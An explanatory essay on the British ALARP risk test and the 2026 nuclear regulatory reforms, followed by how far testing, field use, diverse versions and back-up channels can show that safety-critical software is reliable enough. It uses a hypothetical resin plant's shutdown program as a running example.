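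The test's arithmetic does not produce such a ratchet. If every precaution costs no more than ten times the value of the risk it removes, all of them together cost no more than ten times the value of the whole risk. In HSE's example, the company would reach that limit at about £93,000, however many precautions its engineers thought of. Endless spending requires some other cause, such as targets that keep tightening or decisions made without estimating their cost, both of which Fingleton describes.

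His main example of a target concerns radiation. ONR's assessment principles contain nine numerical targets, each with an upper level that a new facility should at least meet and a lower one below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For people outside a nuclear site, the lower level is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, where a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. ONR derived it from two assumptions:

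- A risk of death of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.
- Each 1,000 mSv adds 5% to a person's risk of dying from cancer, and smaller doses add proportionately less, with no safe threshold. This is the linear no-threshold model.

Dividing 1 in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The legal limit for public exposure is 1 mSv a year. Fingleton adds that ONR lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

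The comparison with natural radiation is less persuasive, because HSE uses the figure of 1 in a million for risks that a business imposes on people, even though they run a much higher risk of dying from causes unrelated to work. Fingleton argues more convincingly that the no-threshold model is uncertain at very low doses. The international commission that recommends the model acknowledges this, but the commission and the British authorities still consider it the best tool available.

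Good practice can also tighten when a new plant adopts an extra safeguard, because inspectors may then expect it of the next plant. During the British assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors objected to the position of the pool for used fuel and cited a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The regulator accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

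Operators often find it easier to add a safeguard than to defend leaving it out. According to Fingleton, expensive air filters at the same reactor reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by pressing for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection. Fingleton found that nuclear operators commonly calculate how much risk a precaution would remove but rarely compare that with the precaution's cost, and he wants regulators to be willing to base decisions on such comparisons.

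He makes a related complaint that safety cases have become paperwork for regulatory approval, and recommends shortening them and removing duplication.

These examples show that people have misapplied the test, and Fingleton himself calls the framework potentially "highly effective" when properly applied. They do not show how much ALARP adds to the cost of British nuclear power. The taskforce did not cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so an outsider cannot check whether the filters or the earthquake savings are typical. The taskforce also started from the government's commitment to new nuclear power.

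### Who decides what is tolerable

Fingleton recommends that ministers, not regulators, define the tolerability of nuclear risk. He argues that tolerability depends on how society values an activity's benefits as well as its dangers. He estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, a benefit regulators cannot weigh when they judge an individual design. In its 2001 document, HSE accepted that the government could properly consider such matters.

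He also wants ministers to direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. The legal duty still applies to those risks today.

39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary from a set of barristers, warns that describing caution as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It also discusses the independence of regulators, who work at arm's length from ministers so that political and economic pressure does not decide questions of safety. A threshold that ministers publish in advance for every plant threatens that independence less than intervention in a single decision would, but the ministers setting it would also want the power stations built.

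In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, Bishop (2025) draws on his experience of nuclear control systems to respond to the taskforce's interim report. Bishop, who works at the safety consultancy Adelard and co-wrote the SHIP approach to safety cases, thinks the report makes some valid points. He has never seen an operator push back against the regulator, which fits Fingleton's account. He has also seen regulation work well, as when a design was refused because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. At the resin plant, the equivalent would be an office computer that could change the 150 °C limit in the shutdown program. Refusing such a design protects the separation on which the rest of the safety case depends, though it might look expensive to the developer.

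Bishop would prefer to settle the rules for proportionality away from the pressure of a live project, in a forum where operators and regulators already fund research together. One of the forum's current projects concerns how much assurance simple digital devices, such as pressure sensors, need. He expects a larger short-term saving from building a series of identical power stations and licensing the design once, which would require no change to ALARP. His firm sells safety assessments to the industry, so he has an interest in the outcome, as do the operators who complained to the taskforce.

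### The Supreme Court and gross disproportion

Fingleton also doubts that the law requires gross disproportion. He relies on a remark by Lord Mance in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), and quotes him as calling the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. He says lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding.

The case concerned hearing loss among knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. Mrs Baker worked in noise of about 86 decibels when the official code of practice set a limit of 90. The Factories Act 1961 required her employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found the employer liable, and suggested that an employer could leave out a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by three to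 two.

In the Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Mance criticised the words "substantial disproportion". Fingleton applies his criticism to "gross disproportion", as does Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. This does little harm to their argument, because a statute that does not support a substantial margin can hardly support a gross one. A bigger problem is that the remark does not bind later courts, though they may find it persuasive. Lord Mance had already concluded that the workplace was safe by the standards of its time, so he did not strictly need to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant, and Lord Dyson agreed. Edwards therefore survives, but with less certainty than HSE's guidance suggests.

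Lord Mance also discussed a 1954 case that resembles Edwards but ended differently. A mine roof fell and killed a worker because of a rare geological condition that nobody could have detected. The House of Lords excused the owner for not propping every roof. Lord Reid considered the rarity of the danger and the cost of propping, but also that props would have given only partial protection and a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter by itself.

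Fingleton's proposed replacement is a similarly broad judgement. New regulations would require people to judge whether a precaution is proportionate, given the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty, and any official guidance. They would also have to consider whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. This would be a change, because HSE currently ignores whether a project would remain viable. Nail, whose law firm Burges Salmon had submitted a test that was the same in substance to the taskforce, expects consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

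### The reforms of 2026

In its March 2026 response, the government accepts the principle of all 47 recommendations, but Minhinick observes that it will not carry out every one as proposed. The response is ambiguous about gross disproportion. In one passage the government promises to define the term in law, and in another it promises to clarify "proportionality", taking Fingleton's suggestions into account. It does not say in either passage whether any margin in favour of safety will remain. The response also states the existing test backwards, as though a company had to act unless the benefit were grossly disproportionate to the cost.

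The company in HSE's example has to install a £50,000 precaution under a factor of 10. If cost only had to be proportionate, it could probably leave the precaution out. The government has promised to consult industry and trade unions on changes that do not reduce protection. If the government removes the margin altogether, it will have to explain how such precautions would still be compulsory.

An expert panel was due to report on tolerability by June 2026, with consultation on the legal test planned for that summer and any changes to be final by the end of the year. The panel was to examine how the nuclear industry uses HSE's framework, including Fingleton's proposed direction to ONR. The government ruled out changes to the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the no-threshold model. ONR's revision of its own principles also covers software reliability.

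Some of the change does not need legislation. In February, ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced an agreement to accept different ways of demonstrating ALARP, with evidence proportionate to the hazard. The agreement encourages people to use earlier decisions and relevant good practice to avoid unnecessary analysis from first principles. That should save work on familiar equipment, but it could also strengthen the habit Fingleton criticises, of treating good practice as a list of requirements, unless operators are willing to explain why a practice does not fit their plant. The government's answer is to make operators responsible for identifying relevant good practice, including from other hazardous industries.

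International radiation protection uses a related rule, that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) after taking economic and social factors into account. ONR regards this rule as broadly equivalent to ALARP. Fingleton notes that an American executive order had already signalled a move away from both ALARA and the no-threshold model. A US proposal of July 2026 would go further than Britain's plans by dropping the ALARA rule. Britain intends to keep the no-threshold model and change how regulators apply it.

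## What must be shown for a computer system, and how far testing can show it

Weighing a precaution against its cost requires an estimate of how often the existing protection will fail. At the resin plant, the weakest part of that estimate is claim 1.2.2, that mistakes in the specification or the program seldom defeat the shutdown system. A computer can run thousands of tests overnight, and this can work well as support for a claim about a shutdown system, but the same method would take about half a million years for an airliner's flight controls. Tests only compare the program with its requirements, so the company also needs reasons to think that the requirements are right.

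### What the case has to establish

Standards for software in aircraft, trains, cars and factories differ in their terms and their demands. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, extracted five principles that they consider common to all of them:

1. The software's safety requirements address the ways in which it could contribute to hazards of the whole system.
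2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers find and deal with any other hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. The confidence behind the other four matches how much the software contributes to the risk.

They number the last one "4+1" because it applies to each of the others.

Some drug infusion pumps registered one press of a key as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could deliver 100. Testers will look for this fault only if someone has written a requirement that one press count once, so the requirements have to come from an analysis of the hazards.

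The second principle was not met in the Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft had a sound top-level requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow it on the ground, must not deploy in the air. Engineers had turned this into detailed requirements about sensor readings, which the software followed exactly. It allowed the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed the reversers only if the weight condition held. The aircraft touched down leaning to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the wet surface without spinning up. The pilots could not override the software, and two of the 70 people on board died.

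Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the third principle with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. A software error probably shut down the descent engines too early, and the testers had not adequately checked how the program handled false touchdown signals.

The fourth concerns behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005 the crew of a Boeing 777 out of Perth received false warnings, and the autopilot made dangerous movements. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. But each restart erased the record of the failure, so when the back-up failed too, the software started using the broken accelerometer again. The resin plant's filter has the same sort of fault, because it discards true readings in a violent runaway.

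The Boeing 777 and the Sizewell B nuclear power station illustrate the fifth principle. If the 777's primary flight computers fail, the crew could lose control of the aircraft, and no other system protects against this. The developers therefore used three redundant channels and produced extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. Sizewell B has a second protection system that does not depend on software, so its operators needed less confidence in the computerised one. Hawkins and colleagues judge confidence by whether the type of evidence suits the claim and how rigorously it was produced. For instance, a review by the programmer's own team is weaker than the same review by outsiders.

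### Three ways to argue it

In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe three approaches that the consultancy Adelard uses to justify a system. The resin company could make claims about the program's behaviour, for example that it closes the valves within two seconds of a reading of 150 °C, and support them with timing tests and analysis of the code. It could show that its developers complied with a recognised standard, such as IEC 61508. Or it could list the known ways such programs go wrong, for example when a counter overflows, and show that none causes a problem here.

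Claims about behaviour relate most directly to the hazard, but the company has to think of the right ones. Adelard works through a checklist of attributes that includes accuracy, response time, security and ease of maintenance, and keeps those that matter for safety in the application. Compliance with a standard works well in a stable field, where long experience supports the recommended practice. It is weaker where technology changes quickly, and it mostly shows how people built the program. A search for vulnerabilities can catch what the other two approaches miss, but only if somebody has seen the problem before.

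Any one of these approaches could miss the faulty filter. The program would pass a timing test in which the temperature rises slowly, and the developers could comply with every clause of a standard and still write the filter. But an engineer who had seen a similar filter reject true readings would find it in minutes. Adelard treats the approaches as complementary, which is sensible because each depends on a different person having thought of a different thing.

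Many systems also contain bought-in software. Bishop and colleagues say the company should show that each such component meets its published specification, suits the application and cannot interfere with the parts around it. They also recommend a separate set of claims about the quality of the safety case, because a true statement about the wrong version of a program does not support the case.

### Why a passed test says less about software

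If a pressure vessel survives a test at 100 kilograms per square centimetre, engineers can assume that it will survive any lower pressure. *Reasonable Design* (Hughes, 1999) uses this example to explain why test results are hard to extrapolate for software. The resin plant's program might respond correctly to 149 °C and 151 °C and still fail at exactly 150 °C, because a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "at least". Inputs to a program can't be ranked from easy to hard, so a correct response to one doesn't guarantee a correct response to nearby ones. There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all.

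For the same reason, engineers cannot build a safety margin into a program as they can by making a steel wall thicker than it needs to be. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities, concludes that people must assume even surprisingly small programs contain design faults.

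Finding and fixing those faults helps less and less as it goes on, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early and the ones left cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system under test. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose to 3.6 times its earlier value, but this took an almost twelvefold increase in total running time. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

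A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Even a one-line change to a program may invalidate all the earlier test results, whereas an engineer can usually calculate how a small change to a bridge has moved the load.

### Whether a program can have a failure probability

Software failures are systematic, but a program can still have a failure probability because its inputs vary. Some engineers reject this idea because they see nothing random about systematic failures. Suppose the shutdown program stops every slow runaway but misses every violent one because of the faulty filter. If 1 runaway in 200 is violent, the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 in 200. All the randomness comes from the reactor. If a new recipe made 1 runaway in 20 violent, the pfd would rise tenfold without any change to the code.

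The company does not know this figure because it does not know about the filter. In his lecture *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017), a computer scientist who was then a director of HSE, distinguishes these two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive, and epistemic uncertainty is about which inputs would make the program fail. Testing can show how the program responds to violent runaways, but not whether the next runaway will be violent.

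A program's failure probability therefore applies only to a stated mix of inputs. For systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, engineers use the probability of dangerous failure per hour (pfh) instead of the pfd.

Daniels and Tudor raise a better objection in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). The usual calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, regardless of earlier runs. But a program can store data that affects later runs. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter on every run, and its output is wrong when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail.

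In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), Ladkin replies that this example breaks the conditions of the calculation and so does not count against it. The analyst has to define a trial, including its starting state, and argue that earlier trials do not affect later ones. Ladkin describes a simplified reactor shutdown device that resets all its memory after each use, so its counter would never reach 65,535. Littlewood and Strigini also defend the calculation for reactor protection in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022). Demands on a reactor protection system may come a year apart, so the outcome of one should have little to do with the outcome of the next.

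Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin less than the titles of their papers suggest. They accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock without memory, and he accepts that nobody may apply the standard figures without checking. Whether the assumption holds for the resin plant depends on the design, because the program monitors the temperature for years between demands and a counter could overflow in that time. The company would need to restart the computers regularly, and test them at different times after a restart, before it could treat every demand alike.

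### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). If the true rate is p or worse, a failure-free run of t hours is therefore at most that likely. To have confidence c that the rate is better than p, the company makes the test long enough for this chance to fall to 1 − c:

e^(−pt) = 1 − c, which gives t = −ln(1 − c) / p

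For a system that acts on demand and fails with probability p each time, the chance of completing n demands without failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), so the exponential formula can also be used to find the number of demands.

| Confidence | Multiply 1/p by | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 per hour | 1 in a billion per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 690 demands | 6,900 hours | 690 million hours |
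| 95% | 3.0 | 3,000 demands | 30,000 hours | 3 billion hours |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4,600 demands | 46,000 hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The resin plant's target is one failure in 1,000 demands. If each simulated runaway lasts ten minutes, the company needs 32 days of testing on one computer to be 99% confident that the system meets this target. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, the same confidence takes more than five years of testing on one computer, and for one in a billion hours it takes about 525,000 years.

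These figures assume that the program never fails during the test. If it failed once and the company left the fault in place, the 4,600 demands would rise to about 6,600. No company would want to leave a known fault in a shutdown system, but repairing it creates a new program, so the company has to start counting again.

Thomas's rule of thumb is that 10,000 failure-free hours provide 50% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. But the formula gives 63%, and reaches 50% after only 6,900 hours. His 50% is instead the probability that the program will survive another 10,000 hours.

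Littlewood and Strigini derived the chance of continued failure-free operation with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer initially favours no particular rate, then after t₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%. This is lower than 63% because even a program that meets the target exactly has only a 37% chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours. The 50% is an average over all the rates that are plausible given the record, some better than the target and some worse.

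Thomas also states the rule correctly, saying that a year without failure justifies only 50% confidence that the next year will also be failure-free. By the same formula, 99% confidence would require 99 failure-free years.

An observer who begins with a strong belief in the program needs less evidence, but the conclusion then rests mainly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours but is willing to test it for only 1,000. That person must more or less believe in those odds before the test starts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) limits this danger by considering many possible starting beliefs together and calculating the worst prediction that any of them allows.

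Faster computers have made some of these tests practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, describes an automated set-up that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would take four hours to complete the 4.6 million tests needed for a pfd of 1 in a million. If the resin plant's program used only the current and previous temperatures, each stored as one of 256 values, the same core could test every combination in under four minutes.

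Testing still needs a way to decide whether each answer is right. Ashmore's set-up compared the program with a formal version of its specification. If the resin plant's specification said to discard sudden jumps, a test of all 65,536 combinations would find no fault in a program that did so. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation makes tests plentiful, doubt about the checker and the test equipment limits what the tests can show. They also deny having set a numerical limit for all software, such as 1 in 10,000, as others had claimed they did.

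### Claims that software is "proven in use"

Suppliers often offer past operation in place of tests. The formula treats both alike, provided that three assumptions hold, which Thomas lists:

- The program will meet the same mix of inputs in future as it did while the evidence accumulated.
- Someone detected and recorded every dangerous failure.
- Nobody changed the software in the meantime.

Daniels and Tudor give an example that breaks the first. A program that cannot handle 29 February is started on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing, and the formula gives 97% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours, but it fails the next day. Ladkin objects that the date is an input and that the record contains no leap day, so the analyst had no basis for the claim. The claim is true, since one failure every four years is less than one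 in 10,000 hours, but it is useless because every copy of the program will fail on the same day.

A supplier might tell the resin company that its shutdown program has run for 10 million hours at other plants without a dangerous failure. If those plants, like this one, need a shutdown once in ten years, the program has faced about 114 demands. The formula then supports a pfd of 1 in 25 at 99% confidence, which is 40 times higher than 1 in 1,000. The other plants may also use slower reactions. An operator who noticed the heat and opened the coolant valve by hand may have kept a failure out of the record. The 10 million hours may also cover six versions of the program. Thomas thinks that most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical systems meet none of the three assumptions, and that customers and regulators accept them far too often.

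The first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is the standard example of how software that worked in one system can fail in another. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but it could not handle Ariane 5's different acceleration, and the launch failed.

Past use is still worth something when the supplier fixes faults and otherwise leaves the program alone. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree*, give a formula for the shortest average time between failures that one should expect after t years of use:

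MTTF ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

Here N is the number of faults at release, d is how many times each fault causes a failure before the supplier fixes it, and e is about 2.718. The supplier has probably already fixed a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that almost never causes them adds little to the failure rate. The worst fault is in between. It causes about one failure in t years and adds on average only 1/(e × t) to the failure rate.

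Suppose a program had ten faults at release, the supplier fixes each one the first time it causes a failure, and users have run the program for a total of 1,000 years across all copies. The program should then average at least 272 years between failures. If a new version adds five faults and has only ten years of use, the guaranteed average for those faults drops to about five years. Software that keeps gaining features may therefore never become more reliable. The formula assumes that repairs work, and someone has to estimate N, the initial number of faults.

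A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate about 90 million hours. If there were no failures, those hours would support a failure rate of about 1 in 20 million per hour at 99% confidence, which is about fifty times higher than 1 in a billion. Supporting 1 in a billion takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours. There were 27,012 commercial jets in service in 2021, according to Daniels and Tudor, and even if all of them ran the same unchanged program, they would need 57 years to accumulate that many. Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show whether one copy can run for a week. Fleet evidence becomes available only after passengers have been exposed to the risk.

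### The reactor and the airliner

Sizewell B and modern airliners both depend on complex software, but their reliability requirements were very different. The computerised protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to argue plausibly that it was free of faults. Engineers nevertheless used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met the target, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 reply.

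Aviation regulators want any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Thomas repeats one explanation of the figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 possible catastrophic failures, and regulators expect none of these 100 types of failure to occur in the life of the fleet, each type may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

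The gap between the two targets is smaller than it looks because they use different units. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, one failure in 1,000 demands would mean one failure every 1,000 years, or about one every 9 million hours. That is around a hundred times less strict than the aviation target, but a few thousand tests could show that the reactor's system had met it. Testing is easier for the reactor because its software matters only after something else has gone wrong, while an airliner's flight controls have to work for the whole flight.

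The target for Sizewell B's protection as a whole was one failure in 10 million demands. Nobody had to show that the software alone met this target, because the second system provided part of the protection. The 1998 study group advised more generally that safety cases should not require more reliability from software than people can demonstrate. Nuclear regulators in several countries have agreed to treat any claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system with "extreme caution".

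For aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would rely on the record of the standard that developers follow, DO-178B and its successor. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that was built to the standard but implemented its requirements incorrectly. This impressive record concerns only the third York principle. Daniels and Tudor themselves list accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe, including the Warsaw accident, the 2007 overrun at São Paulo and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

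Littlewood and Strigini accept that some aircraft software may have reached the target, but they object to claiming this of a new system before it enters service. In their 1993 paper, they calculate that if all n products of a development method have met their targets, someone who started with no opinion of the method should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, the next product has a 1 in 22 chance of missing its target.

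### Several versions of the same program

If no one can show that a single program is reliable enough, a company might have several teams write separate versions and run them all together. If their failures were independent, three versions that each failed once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a billion demands.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions from one specification. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, each version then went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but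 more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had set.

Two programs can fail on the same input because their programmers made the same mistake, but also because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on one demand in a million. With these hard demands, both fail on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, though still only a tenth as often as either program alone.

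Extra versions can therefore help, but it is hard to establish in advance by how much. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of Knight and Leveson's data in which a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times better than a single version. Every team had received the same specification, so none of the versions could correct an error in it. At Warsaw, software written by a second team from the same sensor rule would also have delayed the spoilers.

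The cost of writing many versions of a program used to be the other obstacle to voting between them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate the versions with language models, now that each costs so little. The lower cost does not make the versions' failures independent, and versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 people.

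### A back-up simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2009) describe a different combination, suggested by the Sizewell B reactor. They pair a complex channel, A, with a channel, B, so simple that it might contain no design faults. Either channel can shut the reactor down. An assessor estimates pA, the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would eventually fail if it ran for long enough.

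The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails, even on hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives and is independent of whether A fails on that demand. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that A fails on it and pB is the probability that B is imperfect. The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs cannot be multiplied this way, because if A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and B is then more likely to fail on it too.

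The resin company could add a simple electrical thermostat that opens the coolant valve at 155 °C. If the program fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the thermostat's design contains a flaw, design faults would cause both to fail together no more than once in 20,000 demands. Broken parts would add to this failure rate, and if both devices needed the same valve, a blockage would stop both from working. The thermostat might also open the valve when nothing is wrong and spoil a batch.

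The 1 in 20 is the weak point, because an assessor has to imagine all the thermostats that similar engineers might have designed for this job and estimate what fraction would contain a flaw. The assessor may also doubt both channels for the same reason, such as a rushed project, and then multiplying the two average estimates gives a result that is too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby show that three numbers are enough to set a cautious limit under plausible assumptions, but someone still has to supply those numbers.

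Mathematical proof could support a low value for pB, provided the specification is right. To estimate pB from a proof, an assessor would need to know how often proved properties turn out to be false in service. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting those figures.

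## Why ALARP is hard to justify for software

In the resin company's cost-benefit comparison for claim 1.4, a further precaution for a valve or sensor is usually another piece of equipment. For the shutdown program, it is usually more work on the program itself, such as extra tests, an independent review or a mathematical proof. A short blog post, *ALARP and software* (2007), gives three reasons why the costs and benefits of such work are hard to compare. The work produces information rather than safety, nobody can predict what it will find, and it costs far more than correcting the faults it finds.

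### Tests measure risk without reducing it

If the company simulates 4,600 runaways and the program stops them all, the company has learned more about the program but hasn't made it any safer. *ALARP and software* concludes that ALARP "simply doesn't apply" to rigorous testing. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, list three ways to reduce a risk, none of which is analysis: design it out, add engineered controls, or adopt procedures.

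Like a software test, a technician's monthly valve test does not itself fix anything. The precaution is the test together with the replacement of the valve if it is stuck, and a software test followed by a repair reduces risk in the same way. The company could also respond to a bad result without changing the program, for instance by fitting a thermostat as a back-up. Testing is useless for safety only if no result would change what the company does, as when the plant opens next week and the schedule has no time for repairs.

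A company can work out what extra valve tests are worth because it has a record of how often valves stick. If a valve sticks once in ten years on average, it is stuck about 1/20 of the time with a yearly test and about 1/240 of the time with a monthly test. The company has no such record for the faults in a program written only for its plant, so it can't do the same calculation for software.

### Nobody can price a fault before finding it

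Suppose an explosion at the resin plant would do the same harm as in HSE's example, where eliminating a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year was worth £9,283 over 25 years. To match that frequency, suppose also that this plant's cooling fails once in a century and that the shutdown program fails on one demand in 1,000. A contractor offers to verify the program for £200,000, and the company expects this to halve the explosion risk. The verdict depends on how good the program really is:

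| Program's true pfd | Explosion frequency | Benefit of halving the risk | Cost divided by benefit | Verdict at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 years | £4,642 | 43 | May refuse |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 years | £23,208 | 8.6 | Must verify |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | £46,415 | 4.3 | Must verify |

If 1 runaway in 200 is violent, the faulty filter produces a pfd of 1 in 200. A company with that filter in its program ought to pay for the verification, but by its own calculation it could refuse. The company needs to know the pfd to choose the right row, and it would learn the pfd from the verification.

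The halving of risk is also a guess. It is an average over possible outcomes, since verification might find the one fault that causes nearly all the risk, or nothing that matters.

A company that doesn't know the true explosion rate can still make a reasonable decision by averaging over the possible rates. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is ten times the assumed one, the average benefit is £8,819 and the ratio is 23, so it may refuse. It has to accept once that chance reaches about 37%. If the true rate might instead be 100 times the assumed one, a chance of about 3% is enough. The decision therefore depends mainly on how confidently the company can rule out a very bad program.

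The company can test for a high failure rate in a few hours, before deciding whether to spend £200,000 on verification. A program that failed on one demand in ten would pass 50 realistic simulated runaways only about once in 200 attempts. Spending in stages like this is probably the best answer to the problem, but it works only if the simulations include violent runaways. A team that never thought of them would see 50 passes and be more confident in refusing the verification.

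Another reply is that experience with other programs can indicate what a method is likely to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested its AI model Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. A logic bug is a violation of a rule that the software should follow. Anthropic gave the model the unrepaired code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the unrepaired and repaired versions behaved differently. In half of the trials, Anthropic also supplied the rule.

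| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which runs the program on masses of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which traces the code with symbols in place of values | 0 | 13 from reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

With figures like these, a company could at least replace the guess of "half" with a measured share. But the share of bugs found doesn't measure how much risk has been removed, because a single missed bug may be the one that bursts the vessel. The sample also contains only bugs that somebody had already found. Memory may have helped some models too, since Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model, and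 the later Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine by code review.

Supplying the rule matters most for the resin plant. A reviewer has a good chance of spotting the fault if they know that the valves must close whenever the true temperature passes 150 °C, but if they know only that the program should discard sudden jumps in temperature, the filter will seem to work.

### When the search costs more than the repair

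A company normally estimates a risk before deciding whether to pay for a precaution. That order makes sense if the estimate is cheap and the precaution is expensive. *ALARP and software* points out that in software, finding the problems is the expensive part, and writing the code accounts for only 5–10% of the cost. The post gives no source for that figure, but the faulty filter fits the description, since discovering it might cost £200,000 and removing it means deleting a line or two.

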